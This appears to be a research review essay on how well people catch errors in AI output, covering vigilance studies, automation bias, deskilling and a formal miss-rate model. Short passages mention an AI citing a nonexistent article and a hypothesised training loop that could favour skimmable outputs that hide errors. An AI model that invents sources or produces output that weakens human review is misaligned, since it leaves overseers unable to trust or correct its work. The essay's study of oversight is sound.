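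Some studies of medical images have found no such harm. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not change how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases, measured across all possible criteria. This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because a shift in criterion does not change that measure, and their 2008 re-analysis found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) is harder to reconcile with the other studies, because low prevalence did not increase misses in its experiment, even among novices. Nakashima and colleagues suggest the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

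### Wrong claims in text, code and citations

Most of this evidence comes from people searching for an object in a picture. A reviewer of AI output is looking for a wrong claim, and often nothing on the page shows that it is wrong, so we can't assume the miss rates above apply to lawyers or engineers.

The shift in criterion probably carries over in some form, because it concerns how much evidence a person demands, whatever the evidence is. Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, may be a close parallel to checking a citation. People look for a mismatch between the photographs, much as a lawyer looks for one between a sentence and the judgment it cites. Papesh and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect in face matching, but only when people received feedback on their accuracy.

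Stopping a search early may be a bigger problem with documents than with pictures. The students in Peltier and Becker's study took about five seconds to decide that a display had no target. Tracing one claim to its source can take minutes, so a reviewer can save far more time by not opening the source than a student could by not searching part of a display.

Concept change works in the opposite direction, because people can widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Levari and colleagues tested this with coloured dots, faces and written research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, people began to call ambiguous ones unethical. A reviewer who seldom meets a serious error, and gets no feedback, might similarly start sending work back over minor problems. More correct outputs would then go back for revision, without the reviewer necessarily missing more of the wrong ones.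 Experiments with legal briefs and code could test whether this happens in legal or code review, and how often.

The experiments also cluster at prevalences between 2% and 5%, with few above 10% or below 1%. There is therefore less evidence for AI systems that err in 20% of their outputs, or in one in a thousand.

The rate of each kind of AI error may be a better figure to compare with these experiments than the overall error rate. In Wolfe's mixed displays and in Becker's two-letter search, people missed the rarer target more often even though they regularly found the common one. An engineer may correct a clumsy variable name in every second pull request but encounter a security hole only once in several hundred. If the same pattern holds for code, frequent small corrections would do little to help the engineer notice the security hole.

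## Why do people defer to a system that is usually right?

A reviewer who has come to trust a system can miss its errors even when they are common. Aviation psychologists began to measure this in the early 1990s, when computers had taken over many of a pilot's tasks and left the pilot to supervise. Their volunteers worked on simple flight simulators, but the situation resembles AI review because a machine does most of the work correctly and a person is supposed to catch the errors.

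### A computer that watches the gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. The computer sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to notice.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer fixed the ones it caught within four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

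People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the sessions. When the computer stopped detecting any malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still did not catch up.

Surprisingly, when the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no difference whether it caught 88% of malfunctions or 56%. The less reliable computer left seven malfunctions per block for the person to find and the more reliable one left two, so the rarity of missed malfunctions doesn't explain the result. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first use it,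 and that view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, users have little reason to reassess an AI system that fails at a steady rate, even if the rate is high.

In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was monitoring the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency appeared only when other jobs competed for their attention. A manager who approves AI drafts between meetings is in much the same position as the people who had to steer while monitoring the gauges.

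### Missed warnings and wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the other classic experiment in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and the map did not.

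Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite that information. A lawyer relying on an AI summary of a contract might miss a clause the summary leaves out, which is an omission error, or repeat a deadline it gets wrong, which is a commission error.

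| Events (average per student) | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 events with wrong instructions | 3.9 instructions followed | no instructions |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced only 81%. Overrating the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed it, and a label warning that an AI system makes mistakes may change behaviour less than one might expect.

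The aid still helped overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, people would do better without the aid only if it failed on more than roughly a fifth of events. Skitka also notes in *Automation* that the aided students performed almost exactly as well as the aid, which was right on 88% of events. The gauges were always correct and on the screen, so a student who checked them could have done better than the aid.

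### How complacency and bias overlap

Omission errors look like complacency, because the aid gave no alert and the student had not looked at the gauge. Commission errors are harder to interpret. A person who follows a wrong instruction may have skipped the gauge, read it but trusted the computer over it, or looked without taking in the reading. Placing the evidence beside the AI's claim would help someone who never looked, but would do little for someone who looked and deferred.

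In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues similarly found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

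AHRQ says that a heavier workload makes automation bias worse. It also points out that hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce the burden on clinicians, who may lighten their workload by reviewing the output less carefully.

People who see an algorithm make a mistake often reject it, even when it outperforms humans overall. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion". Whether people defer to an algorithm or reject it seems to depend partly on how hard the task is and how much they know about AI.

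### Does better AI make people try less?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a formal model of effort. As an AI system improves, the person working with it gains less from being attentive, so they become less attentive. A person could then get worse results with a better system than with a weaker one.

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the true scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills, but the recruiters had to infer them. Some recruiters received recommendations from a better algorithm and others from a worse one.

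In an experiment with recruiters, those given a worse algorithm were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard's account. Mollick, who discusses the experiment in *Co-Intelligence*, adds that recruiters with the better algorithm made worse decisions than those with the worse one or none.

This supports the idea that people try less when the AI is good. It is weaker evidence that they should have tried harder, because that depends on how well the algorithm would have done without them. Collins (2024) raises this doubt in the full title of *Human-AI collaboration*, which asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. If a recruiter's own judgement makes the choice worse on average, accepting the recommendation is the right decision, even if it looks lazy.

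Deference does more obvious harm when the AI is wrong about the task at hand. Mollick and his colleagues gave consultants a problem that combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60 to 70%. The researchers selected this problem, so the result doesn't measure the average effect of AI. It does show that people who could have solved a problem themselves may fail to do so when they are given a plausible answer.

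### When rejecting costs more than accepting

In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

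Beck and colleagues varied three things. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, to create a first impression. Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, for finishing in the most accurate tenth. Beck and colleagues then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

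Having to type the right value made people reject fewer values. They let more errors through and raised fewer false alarms, much as if they needed stronger evidence before rejecting anything. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for other factors. The extra work didn't make people less accurate overall, but it shifted their mistakes towards accepting bad output. Rejecting is also more work in most real review, because pressing "approve" takes a second and rejecting something usually means fixing it or explaining what is wrong.

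The kind of error mattered far more than any of the three changes. Workers caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or an invented number, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The bonus made no difference, and neither did the first three values. The second result seems to conflict with the idea that people form a fixed view of a machine early on, but this task had only ten tables, whereas the gauge watchers had two hours to settle into a habit. Workers did speed up, from 71 seconds per table on the first three tables to 48 on the rest.

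Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations should measure such attitudes when they choose reviewers.

That advice may not carry over to an AI system that is usually right. In this test, rejecting all seven values unread would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%, so a general suspicion of AI was bound to help. The sceptics also rejected more correct values, and if only one value in a hundred were wrong, those false alarms would make up most of their mistakes. The finding also comes from only the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey on their attitudes a week earlier, fewer than half of the total.

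### Programmers who checked and still missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to current work with AI agents, which is about code. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Most could remember accepting output without examining it, often deliberately, because they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. Repeated success also led people to stop checking. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

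In the main study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it had a silent defect, which passed the automated checks but broke a less obvious requirement. For the remaining task, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get a passing result before submitting, and were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

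Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had missed one.

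Dissanayake and colleagues then went through everything that participants had typed, run and asked, to see how far each check got.

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
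| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, an agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

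Very few participants skipped checking altogether, but about four in five of the misses may still count as rubber-stamping because the checks probably could not have exposed the defect. In most of those cases, the programmer had done something extra that felt like a check and would have looked diligent in a log of clicks or test runs. Such a log can also miss careful checking, since someone may read the code closely and leave no trace.

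Time was a better sign of whether participants would find the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they found the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded their pulse, but neither measure reliably predicted whether they would find the defect.

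The share of silent defects that participants resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### What made them look harder

Participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first, without checking more often. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but their second-round checks were better aimed.

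Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks. One participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also explain part of the improvement. In the visual-search experiments, feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find, but here many participants learned from their results that they had approved something wrong. Few people who review AI output at work get this kind of feedback.

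Overall, a visible failure did not make participants more careful. They caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after one. The timing seemed to matter, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between.

Those last groups are very small, with 24 tasks from 12 people and 11 tasks from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. In the test on participants, the probability that chance would produce such a difference was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another, but the difference between groups remained after an adjustment for this.

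The results also make it doubtful that a failure puts people on guard and the effect then wears off. If that were true, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, the rate before any failure in the round, but it fell to 9%. One correct task could conceivably have made people more trusting than they were at the start, but it seems more likely that the six people in this group happened to do badly. Tiredness may also have played a part, because the silent defect always came last in its round for that group. The safer conclusion is that one visible failure does not reliably make people more careful for long.

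The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most users of coding agents do, yet they still missed most of the silent defects. The evidence on rare targets suggests that they would miss a larger share if the agent erred less often. One participant, though, said they would check serious work more carefully than these tasks, which felt low-stakes. Small exercises with planted defects cannot show whether rarer errors or higher stakes would matter more in a real codebase.

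### When is it reasonable to defer?

Checking everything would often be a waste. Suppose that checking an output takes *V* minutes and catches the share 1 − *m* of errors, and that an error that gets through costs *L* minutes to put right. The check is worth doing when

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *V*.

The reviewer in the earlier example needs 11.5 minutes to catch 90% of errors. If the AI errs in 10% of outputs, checking saves time when an undetected error would waste more than about two hours. If it errs in 1%, that threshold rises to about 21 hours. Accepting an internal summary that nobody will rely on without checking it is therefore sensible, and some interviewees were making roughly this calculation.

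The calculation is most likely to go wrong in the value of *p*, because a reviewer learns how often the AI errs mainly from the errors they catch. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 39% of the silent defects. A reviewer with that catch rate, working with an AI that errs in 10% of outputs, would find errors in about 4% of them. If they took 4% as the true rate, they would think a thorough check worthwhile only for errors that would waste more than five and a half hours, when the real threshold is about two. They would then check less, catch fewer errors and think the AI even more reliable. Complaints from people who use the output could correct the estimate, but only for errors that somebody eventually notices.

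A good average can also mislead, because past success justifies deference only on similar tasks, and only if somebody verified the results. Mollick's consultants had an AI system that was useful for much of their work, but that was little evidence of how well it would handle a problem with misleading data. The emissions figures are a smaller example. A reviewer who has seen the AI copy numbers accurately has learned almost nothing about whether it applies the reporting rules correctly, and the workers were worst at catching mistakes in applying those rules.

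People can defer to automated checks in a similar way. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed that the solution was correct, although the instructions had warned that the checks were incomplete. A passed check lowers the chance of only the errors it tests for.

Another problem is that the reviewer spends the 11.5 minutes, but a client, a patient or a colleague often bears *L*. A reviewer who counts only their own time will defer too often even if they know the AI's error rate exactly. Accountability for mistakes would help, but the small bonus in *Bias in the Loop* didn't help, perhaps because only a tenth of the workers could win it or because many of them lacked the knowledge to do better.

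Lack of knowledge changes the answer differently, by making a check less likely to find the defect. The beginners resolved one silent defect in six, so 1 − *m* was small for them and, by the formula, checking would often not be worthwhile. One of the programmers said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the test cases. Skipping the check may be reasonable in that situation, but approving the code is not. Someone more likely to find the defect should review it.

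## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the more skilled programmers resolved far more of the silent defects. Most people who now review AI output built their skill by doing the work themselves, before AI did it for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (*Automatica*, 1983) that automation takes this practice away from the people who have to step in when it fails.

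### Bainbridge's irony

Mitchell and colleagues base their case on Bainbridge's argument about machines that take over most of a job while a person supervises and steps in when they fail. Stepping in takes skill and a current sense of what is going on, and people keep up both by doing the work. Both fade when the machine does the work instead. The machine also handles the routine cases, so the ones that reach the person are rare or difficult. As the machine improves, its supervisor therefore gets less practice and harder cases.

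The table illustrates this with invented numbers. An AI system writes 1,000 summaries with 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. The reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones. Then a better system stops making the obvious errors, and the reviewer gradually gets out of practice and catches only 20% of the subtle ones.

| Situation | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors let through | Miss rate |
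|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, practised reviewer | 100 | 84 | 16 | 16% |
| Better system, practised reviewer | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Better system, reviewer out of practice | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

The AI ends up making a fifth as many errors, but just as many get past the reviewer. Much of the rise in the miss rate occurs because the remaining errors are harder to catch on average, which takes the rate from 16% to 60% even if no one loses any skill. The rest of the rise depends on whether reviewers' skill really fades, which researchers can only find out by testing people. Deferring to the computer during a session is a different problem, since a reviewer who defers might still be able to find the error if they looked.

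### Endoscopists on days without AI

Colonoscopy suits such a test because hospitals already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

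Before the AI software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the additional missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

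The detection rate doesn't measure how often endoscopists found an adenoma in patients who had one, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that were missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in each period, the share of them whose adenomas were found fell from 71% to 56%. But the endoscopists may have been just as good at finding adenomas if fewer patients had them in the second period. Patients in that period were slightly younger, and being 60 or older more than tripled the odds that an adenoma was found, although adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

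The centres also did more diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period (1,382) than in the first (795), after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and freed capacity for other patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they do most of their searching, so rushing could explain some of the drop.

Two other results also suggest caution. On days when the software was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI had weakened the endoscopists' unaided performance, and that trials may therefore exaggerate its benefit by comparing it with a weakened control group. But a change in patients or pace could also have lowered detection whether or not the software was on. The unaided detection rate fell from 37.5%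 to 22.4% among the five women, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, who did about three-quarters of the examinations. Chance could explain the men's drop, and the women's rate may just have been unusually high in the autumn before the software arrived.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think that relying on the software made the endoscopists less motivated and less focused when it was off. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse. To rule out other changes over time, the researchers also argue that such experienced people were unlikely to become much better or worse in a few months. The same argument counts against AI having eroded their skills in three months.

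A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of the rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. If AI steadily eroded skill, the decline should have been clearer over three years than over three months. But this study was also observational, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

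Endoscopists in both studies continued to do colonoscopies without AI, and when they used it they still handled the scope and watched the screen. Bainbridge's argument concerns people who have largely stopped doing the work, so neither study fully tests it.

### Developers learning a new library

A person can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned 26 developers to use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the complete solution on request. The other 26 worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and then took a quiz without AI.

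The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use.

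| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
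| Had it debug or verify their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% that Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports for the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33%. The people who handed over the checking learned least and took the longest. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

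The experiment also quizzed people only minutes after the tasks, so it gives little evidence of what they knew a month later. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged delegation. Tom Smykowski, a writer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that the study measures how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and they had presumably kept most of what they already knew. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts lose their skills, but better evidence that people who delegate unfamiliar work do not learn enough from it to check it.

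Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because people who write fewer and shorter requests have less reason to think about the problem. They didn't test this.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than either study. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. They say the present design of AI agents makes this worse, because people are left to approve streams of actions they took no part in.

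Much of the evidence cited for a loss of checking skill concerns something narrower. A study of essay writers found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who were using a language model. That is not surprising when a tool is doing part of the work, and it does not show that anyone writes or checks worse afterwards. Surveys link frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, but Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture cause and effect, and people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions are risky, but people can make them without having lost any ability. Other support comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment.

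Of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues describe, the endoscopy study comes closest to measuring a lasting loss of skill, despite the weaknesses noted above. As they describe it, none of the evidence compares how many AI errors the same people catch before and after months of overseeing AI. It is reasonable to infer from Bainbridge's argument and from research on automation that relying on AI weakens the skill needed to check it, but nobody has measured this directly.

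Bainbridge argues that awareness fades as well as skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes staff at AI companies who say they are losing track of their own projects. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code. These are anecdotes, but awareness of a project could plausibly fade in weeks, whereas a skill built up over decades should last longer. Someone who has lost track can also catch up by reading, if they have the time. The audits the paper proposes, in which staff explain their work to independent examiners without AI help, would show how often staff lose track.

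Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If tired or out-of-practice reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make later errors harder to see. This could happen even if the AI had no intent to deceive. The loop remains a hypothesis, and its strength would depend on how much weight developers give to these approvals.

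### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have let tools replace their skills before, often without harm. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation and let them concentrate on better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect oversight to be difficult, but they do not settle whether losing a particular skill matters.

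An accountant can forget how to add long columns by hand because accounting software does not add them up wrongly, so nobody needs the old skill to check it. People review AI output only because it is sometimes wrong. This suggests that losing the skill to check AI becomes harmless once it errs so rarely that people could use its output unchecked. The loss is dangerous before that point, while errors are too rare to keep reviewers in practice but still frequent or serious enough to need catching. The length of this period will differ between tasks.

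Another reply is that checking may need different skills from doing. A lawyer who checks whether a judgment supports a claim has to be able to read judgments, but doesn't need to have drafted a brief recently. Shen and Tamkin's results give this some support, since the gap between their groups was smallest on questions about reading code. But the gap was largest on debugging, which means finding out what is wrong and why. They think the group without AI became better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. This breakdown was exploratory, and the groups were small.

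If checking is a separate skill, reviewers still have to practise it. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less and reviewed less of other developers' code. These self-reports do not measure ability, but they suggest that moving from writing code to supervising AI does not automatically give engineers more practice at finding faults.

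### What a long-term study would have to measure

Existing field data can't settle this question. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how elite performers develop their skills, found a difference in practice style between cohorts, but its tests do not establish that AI caused it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same people work under each condition in turn.

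A decisive study would run for at least a year and randomly assign people to three groups. One group would do the work unaided, another would only review AI output, and a third would review AI output but still do some of the work by hand each week. The third group matters because the endoscopists, who never stopped working unaided, may have kept skills that full-time reviewers would lose. Each group should include both beginners and experts, since beginners may never learn skills that experts lose only slowly.

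Every few months, all of the groups would review the same kind of AI output, in which the researchers had planted known errors among correct items. The main result would be the share of errors caught and the share of correct items rejected, to show whether reviewers had become worse at telling errors from correct items or only more reluctant to reject anything. The researchers would also need to separate obvious errors from subtle ones and use the mistakes that current AI systems make, because a harder mix of errors can raise a reviewer's miss rate even if their skill has not declined.

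By a standard calculation, such a study would need about 120 seeded errors in each group to detect a fall in the catch rate from 84% to 69%, and about 940 to detect a fall to 79%. The true numbers would be higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the study would also need many reviewers.

The study should also include a few weeks in which the reviewers work by hand again, followed by another test. If their catch rate recovered within days, they had probably only fallen out of the habit of looking, whereas a rate that stayed low would suggest they had lost the skill. An employer could use the recovery time to judge how much unaided practice its reviewers need.

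## As AI errs less, do fewer errors get past the reviewer?

As AI errs less, each output is usually less likely to contain an error that the reviewer misses. But the total number of missed errors may not fall, because people tend to use a better AI system more while its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Reviewers can miss a larger share when their skills fade, their attention is divided or errors become rare. The result depends on how the rise in the miss rate compares with the fall in the AI error rate.

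### How much worse can a reviewer get?

The undetected-error rate, *p* × *m*, falls as long as the miss rate *m* rises by a smaller factor than the error rate *p* falls. If an AI system goes from erring in 10% of its outputs to erring in 1%, fewer outputs are wrong and accepted unless the miss rate rises at least tenfold. The reviewer of the 1,000 summaries started with a miss rate of 10%, so a tenfold rise would mean missing every error. Even if this reviewer accepted every summary without reading it, 1% of them would be wrong, the same undetected-error rate as before.

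Reviewers can't miss more than 100% of errors, so a rising miss rate can cancel only so much of the gain from better AI. Once a new AI makes errors less often than the old AI's errors got past review, its unreviewed outputs contain fewer errors than the old AI's reviewed ones.

The more errors reviewers already miss, the less room they have to get worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors Biro and colleagues planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians' miss rate was 67% to 75%, so it could rise by a factor of 1.5 at most. If the AI's error rate fell tenfold, the undetected-error rate would fall at least 6.7-fold, even if the physicians caught none of the errors.

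The number of undetected errors is *N* × *p* × *m*, where *N* is the number of outputs. It falls only if *p* × *m* shrinks by a larger factor than *N* grows.

### How suspicious should a reviewer be?

Suppose a reviewer never tires and knows both the AI's error rate and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let a missed error do *R* times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer should reject an output when accepting it would do more expected harm than rejecting it.

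Before the reviewer looks, the odds that an output is wrong are *p* to 1 − *p*. The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is to come from a wrong output than from a right one. The reviewer should therefore reject when

likelihood ratio × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *R* > 1,

or, after taking logarithms, when

ln(likelihood ratio) > ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln(*R*).

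The first term on the right is the earlier rule for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. The second term lowers the threshold for flagging an error when misses do a lot of harm.

On the diagram of two curves, each curve peaks d′/2 from the midpoint, and the log likelihood ratio at a distance *x* to the right of the midpoint is d′ × *x*. The criterion therefore sits at

*x* = (ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln(*R*))/d′,

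and the miss rate is the part of the "wrong" curve to the left of it.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a missed error is as bad as 20 false alarms. If the AI errs in 10% of outputs, the criterion *x* is (ln 9 − ln 20)/2, or −0.40. The "wrong" curve peaks at +1, which is 1.40 standard deviations above the criterion. About 8% of the curve lies to the left of the criterion, so the reviewer misses 8% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, the criterion moves to 0.80 and the reviewer misses 42% of errors. At 0.1%, it moves to 1.96, past the peak, and the reviewer misses 83%.

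The calculation holds sensitivity fixed while the criterion moves. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern on average when they pooled the visual-search experiments.

### The same hundred errors

If people use the AI ten times as much each time its error rate falls tenfold, the total number of errors stays at 100.

| AI error rate | Outputs | Errors let through | Undetected-error rate | Good outputs sent back |
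|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.81% | 247 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 42 | 0.42% | 356 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% | 156 |

Each output is about ten times safer at the end than at the start, but about ten times as many errors get through. The reviewer hasn't become tired, careless or less skilled, and each decision was the best one given the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms. If they kept the criterion they had used when the error rate was 10%, they would still catch 92 of the 100 errors among the 100,000 outputs, but they would also send back about 27,400 good ones. That is about 360 extra false alarms for each extra error caught, when catching an error is assumed to be worth only 20.

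The reviewer's contribution shrinks quickly as the AI errs less. The benefit of reviewing 1,000 outputs instead of accepting them all, measured in false alarms, is about 1,590 when the AI errs in 10% of them, 80 when it errs in 1%, and 1.8 when it errs in 0.1%. These figures leave out the reviewer's time, which must at some point outweigh the benefit. For many tasks, that probably happens well before the error rate falls to 0.1%.

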